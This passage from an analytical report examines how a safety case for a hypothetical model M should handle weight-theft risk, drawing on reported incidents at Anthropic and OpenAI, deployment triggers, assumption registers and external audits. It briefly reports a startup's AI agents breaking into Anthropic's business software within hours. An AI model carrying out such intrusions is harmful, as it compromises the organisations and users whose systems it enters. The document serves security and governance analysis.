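If Anthropic is right about the weights, the intrusion does not rebut a claim that they are secure, but it affects some parts of such a claim more than others. M's premise rests on sub-claims about outsiders, insiders, suppliers and detection, and a similar intrusion at M's developer would affect three of them.

The sub-claim about suppliers would suffer most. A developer might have listed only the suppliers with access to the servers holding the weights, which would leave out sales software. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report for the *Washington Post*. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the story, reports that he considered the problem significant and thought Anthropic could have managed its outside software better, though he acknowledged that every company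 finds this difficult.

The evidence on outsiders is mixed. Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, reported Anthropic's statement that Cathedral had spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before it turned to the business tools. Those failed attempts give the sub-claim a little support. But Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum, so the point where it stopped does not show that a thief could have gone no further.

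Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. At the ten megabytes a second assumed earlier, a thief would need 56 hours to copy a two-terabyte model, so a same-day response would be fast enough to prevent a full copy. However, it is unclear how much the monitoring missed, and a thief could read many messages in a day.

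Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a measure that helps to show why the same incident can be serious for one claim and minor for another. If *e* is the new evidence and *c* is the claim, the measure is

[P(*e* if *c* is true) − P(*e* if *c* is false)] ÷ [P(*e* if *c* is true) + P(*e* if *c* is false)].

The measure runs from −1, for evidence that counts decisively against the claim, to +1, for evidence decisively in its favour. Take the claim that the developer has secured every supplier whose software connects to its systems. An intrusion like Cathedral's might have a 5% chance of happening if the claim is true and a 60% chance if it is false, which gives −0.85. For the claim that outsiders cannot reach the weights, the chances might be 50% and 70%, which gives −0.17. These inputs are invented, and Bloomfield and Rushby mostly recommend judging evidence as low, medium or high without calculating,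 but they illustrate the difference between the two claims. An intrusion into business software is quite likely whether or not the weights are well protected, so it is only weak evidence that they are not.

After such an intrusion, M's developer should mark the supplier sub-claim as challenged and first find out whether the systems the intruders reached could give them a path to the weights. An IT system that can reset the password of an engineer with access to the weights would matter far more than a database of salaries. *W* keeps its support if the developer can rule out such a path; otherwise the intrusion is a loss of evidence rather than a near miss.

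Anthropic took some of these steps. According to 凤凰网, it informed federal officials, disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed their repairs, and found no sign that anyone else had used the weaknesses. It also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and of failing to disclose everything Cathedral had done in Anthropic's systems. If Cathedral did leave things out, its report would be an incomplete account of where the agents went, and a reviewer would have more reason to ask for Anthropic's own records.

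### The arrest at OpenAI

The other incident involved an insider. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found a recorder in an executive conference room on about 30 September. It was plugged into the back of a television and concealed in toilet paper. OpenAI concluded that someone had installed it about two days earlier. Meetings in the room often covered confidential research, technical progress and the company's dealings with governments. The FBI arrested an engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025, and prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations.

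OpenAI said that "at this time" it had no indications that the arrested employee had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The value of that statement depends on whether the company's records would have shown improper access. If they cover every attempt to read the weights during his 15 months of employment, and someone has checked them all, the lack of indications is good evidence, but if they go back only 90 days, they provide no evidence about his first year.

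The alleged bugging concerns a room rather than a server, so it does not contradict a claim that the weights are secure. But it weakens some of the evidence a developer might offer about insiders. M's developer could no longer cite its vetting with the same confidence if an employee who had passed it turned out to be a spy. It would have to find out what access to the weights that person had or could have requested, and whether other staff had gone through the same checks.

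An incident like this also calls for a review of the attackers that the developer left out. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reported prosecutors' allegations that the engineer had been in contact with the Saudi royal family, and that a Saudi military official bought plane tickets for his wife and son. If the allegations are true, he may have been an insider working for a state. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard excludes such insiders from the attackers it covers. A safety case that relied on a similar standard could keep its security claim unchanged after such an arrest, because the claim never covered such insiders. But the arrest would weaken the support for the top claim, which depends on the unstated assumption that no state will use an insider. The safety case should state that assumption so that reviewers can challenge it.

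The recordings could also help someone steal a model later, for example by revealing which team is moving it and when. According to the Associated Press's *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (2026), OpenAI had evidence that the engineer planned to put more devices elsewhere in the building. M's developer would therefore have to find out which security arrangements people had discussed in the affected rooms, and change any that depended on secrecy.

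The police investigation can also conflict with the security response. ABC News reported that OpenAI added a camera to the room, which filmed the engineer returning to check behind the television the week after staff found the recorder. Watching a suspect may produce the evidence for an arrest, but meanwhile the suspect can still enter the building. M's developer should decide in advance that anyone under such suspicion immediately loses access to the weights, under some pretext if necessary, even if investigators want everything else to look normal.

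### The three events in Model M's case

Suppose M's safety case also includes two inability claims. The developer tested one by giving its testers M's weights to fine-tune, and the other only through the public interface.

| Part of the case | After a theft | After a loss of evidence | After a near miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| *W*, the security premise | Defeated | Unsupported until the developer has evidence about both the gap and the future | Challenged, but stands if the developer can rule out a path to the weights |
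| The conditional claim, "if *W*, then *R*" | True, but no longer applies | True, but nobody knows whether it applies | True, and applies if *W* stands |
| *S*, that the safeguards hold | Needs new tests against attackers who have practised on a copy | Stands if the weights are still secure | Stands, unless the intruders learned how the filters work |
| *R*, that the total risk is below T | Unsupported, and false if the estimated risk after a theft is above T | Unsupported | Supported again once the developer answers the challenge |
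| Inability claim tested with the weights | Survives, until the thief gets more out of M than the testers did | Survives | Survives |
| Inability claim tested through the interface | Unsupported | Unsupported | Stands if *W* stands |
| Who must act | The head of security warns the executive and protects other models; the safety team writes a replacement case; the executive decides what to do with M and informs the board and government | The security team investigates and repairs; the safety team recalculates the risk; the executive decides by a deadline | The security team answers the challenge; the executive reviews any excluded attackers it brings to light |

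### Correcting a deployment and recovering a copy

The misuse safety case by Clymer and colleagues includes a policy for correcting a dangerous deployment within one month. If the developer predicts from an evaluation that the risk will pass the threshold, it improves the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricts access. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month period arbitrary and use it to stand for a cautious estimate of how long the developer will need. They advise developers to rehearse their response before deployment.

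A month is short enough in the simulation described earlier, where the risk takes three months to pass the threshold. People who want to cause harm need time to use the model, and the developer can shut them out before most finish. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a month would be too slow if an unguarded model could help someone cause large-scale harm within days, and leave such fast threats to future work. They also assume that a new jailbreak does not change how many people attempt misuse or when they start, but a widely reported leak could easily attract more people.

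After a theft, the last resort in the one-month policy, withdrawing M from the public, no longer removes most of the risk. It ends only the risk through the interface, which was 0.1% in the example. Nearly all of the 5% remains because it comes from the stolen copy. If that copy is equally dangerous every year, the chance of a catastrophe over three years is about 14%, whether or not M is still on sale. Brundage compared weights to private cryptographic keys, but a developer can't revoke stolen weights the way an owner can revoke a stolen key.

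Withdrawing M could even do harm. Some of M's customers may use it to find and repair flaws in their own software, and they would lose it while the thief kept a copy. The developer still has reasons to restrict M for a time, particularly if the thief's practice has exposed holes in its filters or if nobody yet knows how the thief got in. But the developer should not present withdrawal as a remedy for the theft.

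Clymer and colleagues estimate expected harm by multiplying the number of misuse attempts by the average chance of success and the damage from a successful attempt. Safeguards no longer help against someone with an unguarded copy of the model, but the developer and the government can still try to reduce each of these quantities. They can ask hosting companies to remove copies, so that fewer people make an attempt. They can also warn laboratories that sell dangerous materials, so that fewer attempts succeed, and prepare hospitals or network operators, so that a successful attack does less damage. Clymer and colleagues mention improvements in society's resilience as an alternative to safeguards on an interface, and after a theft these improvements may be most of the protection that remains.

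Before a theft, by contrast, withdrawing M can greatly reduce the risk. If the developer loses its evidence of security, it can stop serving M and move the weights to a few offline machines, where they are harder to steal. A developer that waits for proof of theft misses the period when withdrawal would have helped most.

### What a trigger would have to specify

A developer can decide in advance which events will make it act. Otherwise the executive has to decide during an emergency, when stopping M would cost money and the evidence is still unclear. A useful trigger specifies something that staff can observe. For example, software can detect that a server holding M's weights has sent more than 50 gigabytes to an unknown address, but it may take months to conclude that the weights have been stolen.

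Bloomfield and Rushby suggest finding good triggers with a countercase, which is a structured argument for the opposite of the top claim. M's developer could ask a small team to argue that the weights are not secure and to note where its argument lacks evidence. An event that would fill one of those gaps is a good candidate for a trigger.

The deadline should depend on how fast the risk grows. A suspicious transfer from a server that holds the weights needs a response within hours. For a loss of evidence, the developer can work out how long its remaining margin will last. Suppose 2.5 percentage points of the 8.2% limit are unused, and reviewers put the probability of theft at 20% a year while the evidence is missing. That is about 1.8% a month, so the margin lasts about six weeks. The developer has to count from when the control failed, not from when somebody noticed. If a control has been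 off for 11 months, as the filters at Anthropic were, the margin ran out long before the investigation began.

A trigger also has to allow for false alarms. Suppose M's systems raise ten false alarms a year, the yearly chance of a real theft is 3%, and the systems would catch 90% of real thefts. Then only about one alarm in 370 is real. A developer that withdrew M after every alarm would soon stop following its own rule. It should begin with steps that cause little disruption and are easy to reverse, such as cutting a server's outside connection, and save withdrawal for alarms it cannot resolve in time.

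For M, a trigger for the loss of one important control might read:

> If the limit on outgoing data has been off for more than 24 hours at any site that holds M's weights, the security team will disconnect that site within one hour of finding out. Within seven days, the team will use independent records to show the executive that nobody copied the weights while the limit was off. If it cannot, the developer will stop serving M and move the weights offline until the executive approves a new safety case.

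Most importantly, the developer should set a default for what happens to M if the security team cannot determine whether the weights were stolen. Otherwise, M could stay in service indefinitely while the investigation continues. The developer should also name the person who reports the failure and give somebody else the authority to act if that person is absent or under suspicion. Even with these measures in place, a trigger works only if someone detects the theft.

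### What a replacement case would have to argue

After a near miss, the developer may only need to add the challenge and its answer to the existing case. After a loss of evidence, it needs to support two separate claims, each with its own evidence: that nobody took the weights during the gap, and that they are secure from now on. If it cannot support the claim about the gap, the executive may accept the remaining doubt, but the replacement case should include an estimate of how likely a theft was.

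After a theft, new security evidence cannot restore the old argument, because the weights are already out. A replacement case would have to start from the fact that someone else has M and answer at least these questions:

1. Who probably has the copy, and are they likely to use it, sell it or publish it?
2. What can M do without safeguards, after fine-tuning by someone with the thief's resources?
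3. How much have measures outside the company reduced the chance of an attack or the damage it would do?
4. Do M's remaining safeguards still hold against people who have practised on a copy?
5. How did the thief get in, and which other models could the same route reach?

The developer could prepare much of this before a security failure. It could fine-tune M for harmful purposes in a secure laboratory, estimate the damage that different thieves could do, and agree with the government whom to warn. It can't answer the first and last questions until the investigation.

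If the estimated risk from the stolen copy of M is 5%, no argument about filters can support a top claim that the total risk is below 0.5%. The developer might therefore base the top claim of its replacement case on added risk, arguing that keeping M on sale adds very little to the danger the stolen copy already creates. That may well be true, and it may be a good reason to let customers keep using M. But the argument becomes easier to make as the theft becomes more damaging. If thousands of people had downloaded M, serving it to one more customer would add almost no risk, and the developer could present its worst security failure as grounds for approval. A replacement case based on added risk should therefore also state the total risk, and the board should approve the developer's other models only after seeing new evidence that their weights are secure.

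## How reviewers can see the dependency

After a theft, M's executive will reopen the approval only if somebody remembers that it depended on the weights being secure. People can forget this, or never find out, even when the developer stated the premise in the safety case.

### How a condition gets lost

An author draws an assumption once, beside the top goal, although it applies to everything underneath. In an 80-page safety case for M, the assumption might be on page 3 and the filter test results on page 52. A specialist who reviews only page 52 sees good results but no reminder that they hold only while attackers have no copy to practise on.

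The safety team then summarizes the case in ten pages, the executive's staff cut that to a one-page memo, and whoever writes the board's minutes reduces the memo to a sentence. Each writer cuts qualifications. If each has an 80% chance of keeping the condition about theft, it reaches the minutes only about half the time.

The public version of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report lost a qualification in a similar way, though on a different subject. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described AI as speeding up the company's research substantially, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two. It suspected the true figure was lower but considered more than two plausible. An outside evaluator who read the private version calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The published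 sentence may well have been true, but readers could not tell from it how close the estimate was to two.

Reviewers can also miss a condition because of where it appears. In the same report, Anthropic sets out its argument about misaligned models as eight numbered claims, starting on page 27. It discusses weight security on page 82, in an appendix, under a heading about blocking interventions. A reader working from the contents list could not tell which of the eight claims depends on weight security.

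### What each stage of a review would catch

The GSN standard includes a staged review process, which SCSC took from a 2007 workshop paper by Tim Kelly. A full review of M's case would go through five stages:

1. **Comprehension:** work out what the case claims, what it offers as support and what it takes as given.
2. **Well-formedness:** look for faults in the structure, such as a goal with nothing beneath it or an argument that runs in a circle.
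3. **Expressive sufficiency:** ask whether the case states enough for a reader to judge it.
4. **Criticism:** look for reasons why the support may be too weak or the conclusion wrong.
5. **Evidence audit:** check that the evidence exists and shows what the developer says it shows.

AI developers' reports take more work to comprehend than most safety cases because they are written in prose. SCSC has an annex on converting a written argument into a diagram, and a reviewer who did this for M would have to decide which shape each sentence about security belongs in.

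The form of the security premise affects which stage is likely to expose it.

| Form of the premise in M's case | Stage likely to expose it | What the reviewer would find |
|---|---|---|
| "M's weights are held securely" in a context box | Comprehension | A statement that could be false, with no support |
| Undeveloped goal | Well-formedness | A diamond with no argument beneath it |
| Part of the definition of "deployment" | Expressive sufficiency | A top claim that covers only a world without theft |
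| Declared assumption | Criticism | A top claim that fails if the assumption is false |
| Left out entirely | Criticism | Safeguards that could all hold while a stolen copy does harm |
| Argued claim | Evidence audit | For example, an intrusion test that predates the newest data centre |

A declared assumption is visible, but reviewers can easily overlook it. It meets the structural rules, because an oval is supposed to have nothing beneath it. Auditors work from a list of evidence, so their audit doesn't cover an assumption, which has none. If M's developer paid for a check of the diagram and an audit of the evidence, but nobody criticised the argument, both reviewers could finish satisfied without discussing weight theft.

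To avoid missing a dependency on weight security, reviewers can cross out that premise wherever it appears and check which conclusions still hold. In M's case, the top claim and the filter results would no longer hold, but an inability claim that testers had checked with access to the weights still would.

### A headline that keeps its condition

People will copy the headline conclusion into memos and minutes, so the developer should put the condition inside it. For M, the headline might read:

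> Until 31 March 2027, the risk of a catastrophe from misuse of M, including any stolen copy, is below 0.5% if states have less than a 5.3% chance of stealing M's weights. We have evidence that other thieves have less than a 3% chance, but we have no evidence about states.

The figures come from the earlier example, in which the board could tolerate a total theft risk of 8.2%. The headline is conditional only on claims the developer has not supported. The 3% figure has its own argument, which a reader who doubts the figure can check.

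A vaguer condition, such as "provided the weights remain secure", would be accurate but would soon become boilerplate that nobody has to think about. If the condition gives a probability and names a group of attackers, a board member can disagree with it. Someone who thinks that states have a one in ten chance of success can see at once that the conclusion does not hold.

### A register of assumptions

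A headline has room for one or two conditions, and M's case may have dozens, so the developer can keep the rest in a register. Safety engineers already do something similar with hazard logs. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* describes how an organisation uses these logs to track the hazards it must deal with, sometimes linking them to a system that assigns the work. For each risk that remains, a "risk owner" decides whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it.

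An entry for M's assumption about states could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Statement | No state obtains a usable copy of any version of M's weights between the end of training and the expiry of this entry |
| Status | Assumed, without supporting evidence |
| What relies on it | The top claim, the filter tests, and one inability claim that testers checked only through the interface |
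| Highest tolerable probability that it is false | 5.3%, if the 3% figure for other thieves is right |
| Reasons to doubt it | Many specialists think the most capable states could rob any developer |
| Owner | The executive who approves M |
| Who reports changes | The head of security |
| Expires | 31 March 2027, or earlier if anyone copies the weights to a new site, a much better hacking model appears, or someone challenges the assumption |
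| If nobody renews it | The headline lapses, and M takes no new customers until the executive decides |

The last row matters because an expiry date with no consequence is only a reminder. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) similarly proposes that each finding by an outside auditor state its assumptions and lapse automatically when an important one fails, because a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. It proposes combining periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance, with extra reviews after major changes and automatic monitoring of whatever changes fastest. At M's developer, software could check the limit on outgoing data every minute, and an auditor could review staff vetting once a year.

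A register can also become so long that nobody reads it. The developer should sort the entries by how much the estimated risk would rise if each were false. In the example, theft raises the risk from 0.1% to 5%, so entries about theft would probably be near the top.

### Drawing what depends on security

A diagram with one box per argument, instead of one per claim, can show how many safety arguments depend on the same security case. In GSN, this is an architecture view. M's developer might have separate arguments about biological misuse, cyberattacks, M's own behaviour and an older, weaker model. If arrows run from the first three to the security case, a reviewer can see that a security failure would reopen three approvals, and that an hour checking the security case is worth more than an hour checking any one of the other arguments.

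The developer can also attach a confidence argument to the assumption. Core GSN does not let an author put evidence beneath an assumption, but the third version of the standard added the assurance claim point, a small black square on an arrow. The square links to a separate argument for trusting the connection. On the arrow between M's top goal and its security assumption, the square would link to an argument based on whatever the developer knows about the chance of theft.

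This keeps the main diagram short and lets the developer be open about weak support. The confidence argument for the assumption about states might contain three specialists' estimates: 2%, 6% and 15%. Two of those are above the 5.3% limit, so the board would learn that it was accepting a disputed assumption.

However, a developer could use the square to blur the difference between assuming a premise and arguing for it. If the argument behind the square contains evidence, the developer has argued for the premise, and a reviewer should examine it as strictly as any other claim. If the argument only restates the assumption, the square adds no support for it.

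### What to publish and what to show an auditor

None of these methods requires the developer to publish a secret. A thief learns nothing about M's servers from a statement that M's safety depends on keeping its weights secure. A list of the attackers that the security case excludes is more sensitive, because it might encourage one of them to attack. But Anthropic has published such lists, and a capable state will form its own view of a company's defences.

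M's developer could therefore publish the headline, the attackers it covers and excludes, the owners' job titles and the expiry dates. The board and an outside auditor should also see the intrusion reports, the inventory of copies and the exact limit on outgoing data. Details of unrepaired weaknesses should stay on the developer's machines. Brundage and colleagues suggest this arrangement for the most sensitive material, which a few members of the audit team would read on site under a strict confidentiality agreement. They would publish summarised or redacted reports and give full ones to boards, executives and sometimes regulators.

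Their proposal also fits the security premise well. They list information security as one of four kinds of risk that auditors should cover, and they want audits of the whole company, because auditors can reach wrong conclusions by examining one component as if it were enough. An audit that found M's filters excellent but simply assumed the weights were secure would make that mistake.

Brundage and colleagues also define four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can give. Auditors rely more on what the company gives them at the lower levels, and can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest. Brundage and colleagues call the first level the peak of current practice and recommend the second as a near-term goal for leading developers. The third and fourth are not yet feasible. For now, an auditor of M would have to take some things on trust,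 such as the developer's statement that its inventory lists every copy, so the register should list that as another assumption.

### METR's reviews as a test

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that the company had begun to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some was commercially sensitive. Instead, the evaluators would see the unpublished material and share evidence and reasoned conclusions.

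METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how this can work when the secrets are important. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, was studying how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Its work is not direct evidence about weight security, but it also had to support a conclusion with evidence that readers could not see.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so, and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted information. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR published its main conclusions anyway, with a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

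Readers could therefore see the dependency, which most company reports do not allow, but they still could not judge it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR reported no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, while Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR also acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its staff and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it.

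*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), published six weeks earlier, helps explain the difficulty. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that scientists outside a company will generally have to trust that evaluators are not lying, but should not have to trust their judgement on hard scientific questions. She argues that evaluators should publish enough for readers to form their own views, which also lets people find out which evaluators are any good.

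For weight security, this suggests that an auditor's statement can replace some kinds of evidence better than others. An honest, competent auditor who has read the logs can settle factual questions for everyone else, such as whether the limit on outgoing data was on throughout March. But it takes judgement to conclude that criminals have less than a 3% chance of stealing the weights, so readers also need the auditor's reasoning, the range of opinion within the team and preferably a second auditor's estimate. An auditor can't decide for the board how much risk to accept.

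Cotra also doubts that auditing should come first. She thinks companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify, so outsiders should concentrate on producing new evidence. "M's weights are secure" is vague in the same way. The longer version specifies the attackers, the period and the probability, so investigators could at least try to disprove it. Her remedy of publishing nearly everything suits weight security less well, because potential thieves could read the published material too.

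The terms of a review matter as much as the access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked under weaker terms a few weeks earlier for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed their review. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers disclosed the arrangement. But if M's developer can block publication, the absence of a critical audit is not evidence that every audit went well. For a pilot report in 2025, METR saw both the full and the redacted drafts and commented on the company's redactions. M's auditor should have that right too, because readers can't see what the developer removed and need to know whether removing it was reasonable.

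The reviews also show that an evaluator with privileged access can still disagree in public. In a review of the February Risk Report's section on automated research, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. It objected to the size, questions and framing of a staff survey Anthropic had used as evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models covered by the August report posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In both reviews, METR separates whether a conclusion is right from whether the report supports it. M's auditor should do the same, since M's weights might be safe even if the developer's argument for their safety is poor.

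Some readers will want more than an evaluator's word. In November, the chair of a House of Commons committee asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, saying the redacted material could accelerate other developers. She accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify. The chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that Anthropic could have a good reason not to publish the material and still show it to the committee in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December.

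Byrne's point applies to weight security, but a confidential copy of M's intrusion reports would give thieves another target. M's developer could instead let officials read the reports on site. The developer should decide who qualifies before anyone asks, because a refusal during a dispute will look like concealment even when it is justified.

A useful public statement from M's auditor might read:

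> In January 2027 we read the full intrusion reports and the inventory of copies. They support the 3% figure for the attackers listed, but we did not examine attacks by states. We relied on the company's word that the inventory is complete. The company removed four passages from our report, one of which is important to our conclusion.

### What visible structure would not fix

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticises how AI researchers have borrowed safety cases from other industries. Ibrahim Habli, one of its three authors, contributed to the GSN standard, and the paper unsurprisingly favours established methods. Its criticisms rest on close reading of published work, not on evidence that those methods would make AI safer. Several of the criticisms apply to weight security, and clearer diagrams would address only some of those.

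One complaint about AI safety cases is that they sometimes put evidence directly beneath a claim, with no argument to connect them. The paper that makes this complaint gives the example of a claim in the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues that the system poses no risk of new kinds of attack. Visible structure makes such gaps much easier to notice. If M's developer placed a list of security controls directly beneath "M's weights are secure", a reviewer could see that nobody had explained why those controls would stop the attackers in question.

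Critics also complain that researchers divide the subject into pieces, such as a separate safety case for the first stage of training, and lose sight of how the pieces affect each other. A separate security case has the same risk. A diagram of the links between the cases reduces that risk, provided that someone is responsible for checking how the cases affect each other.

The paper mainly objects that AI safety cases concentrate on the decision to deploy. It argues that aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful choices throughout their design, not just because the engines passed their tests. The equivalent choices for M include how many people could copy its weights during training and where early versions were stored. A register can show that nobody recorded those choices, but any copy an engineer took home two years ago would still be outside the developer's control.

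The safety case's structure also wouldn't show whether the developer had done as much as it should. The paper recommends the British principle of reducing risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which means making improvements until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth. Suppose M's developer could cheaply reduce the chance of theft from 6% to 3%. Both figures are within the 8.2% limit, so the safety case would look complete either way, but under the British principle the developer should still make the improvement.

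The paper also warns of "paper safety", in which people write a safety case to confirm a decision they have already made. A neat register does not prevent this and could make such a case look more respectable. A reviewer who finds that M's executive has renewed the assumption about states four times, in the same words and without new evidence, should ask what would have led the executive to refuse.
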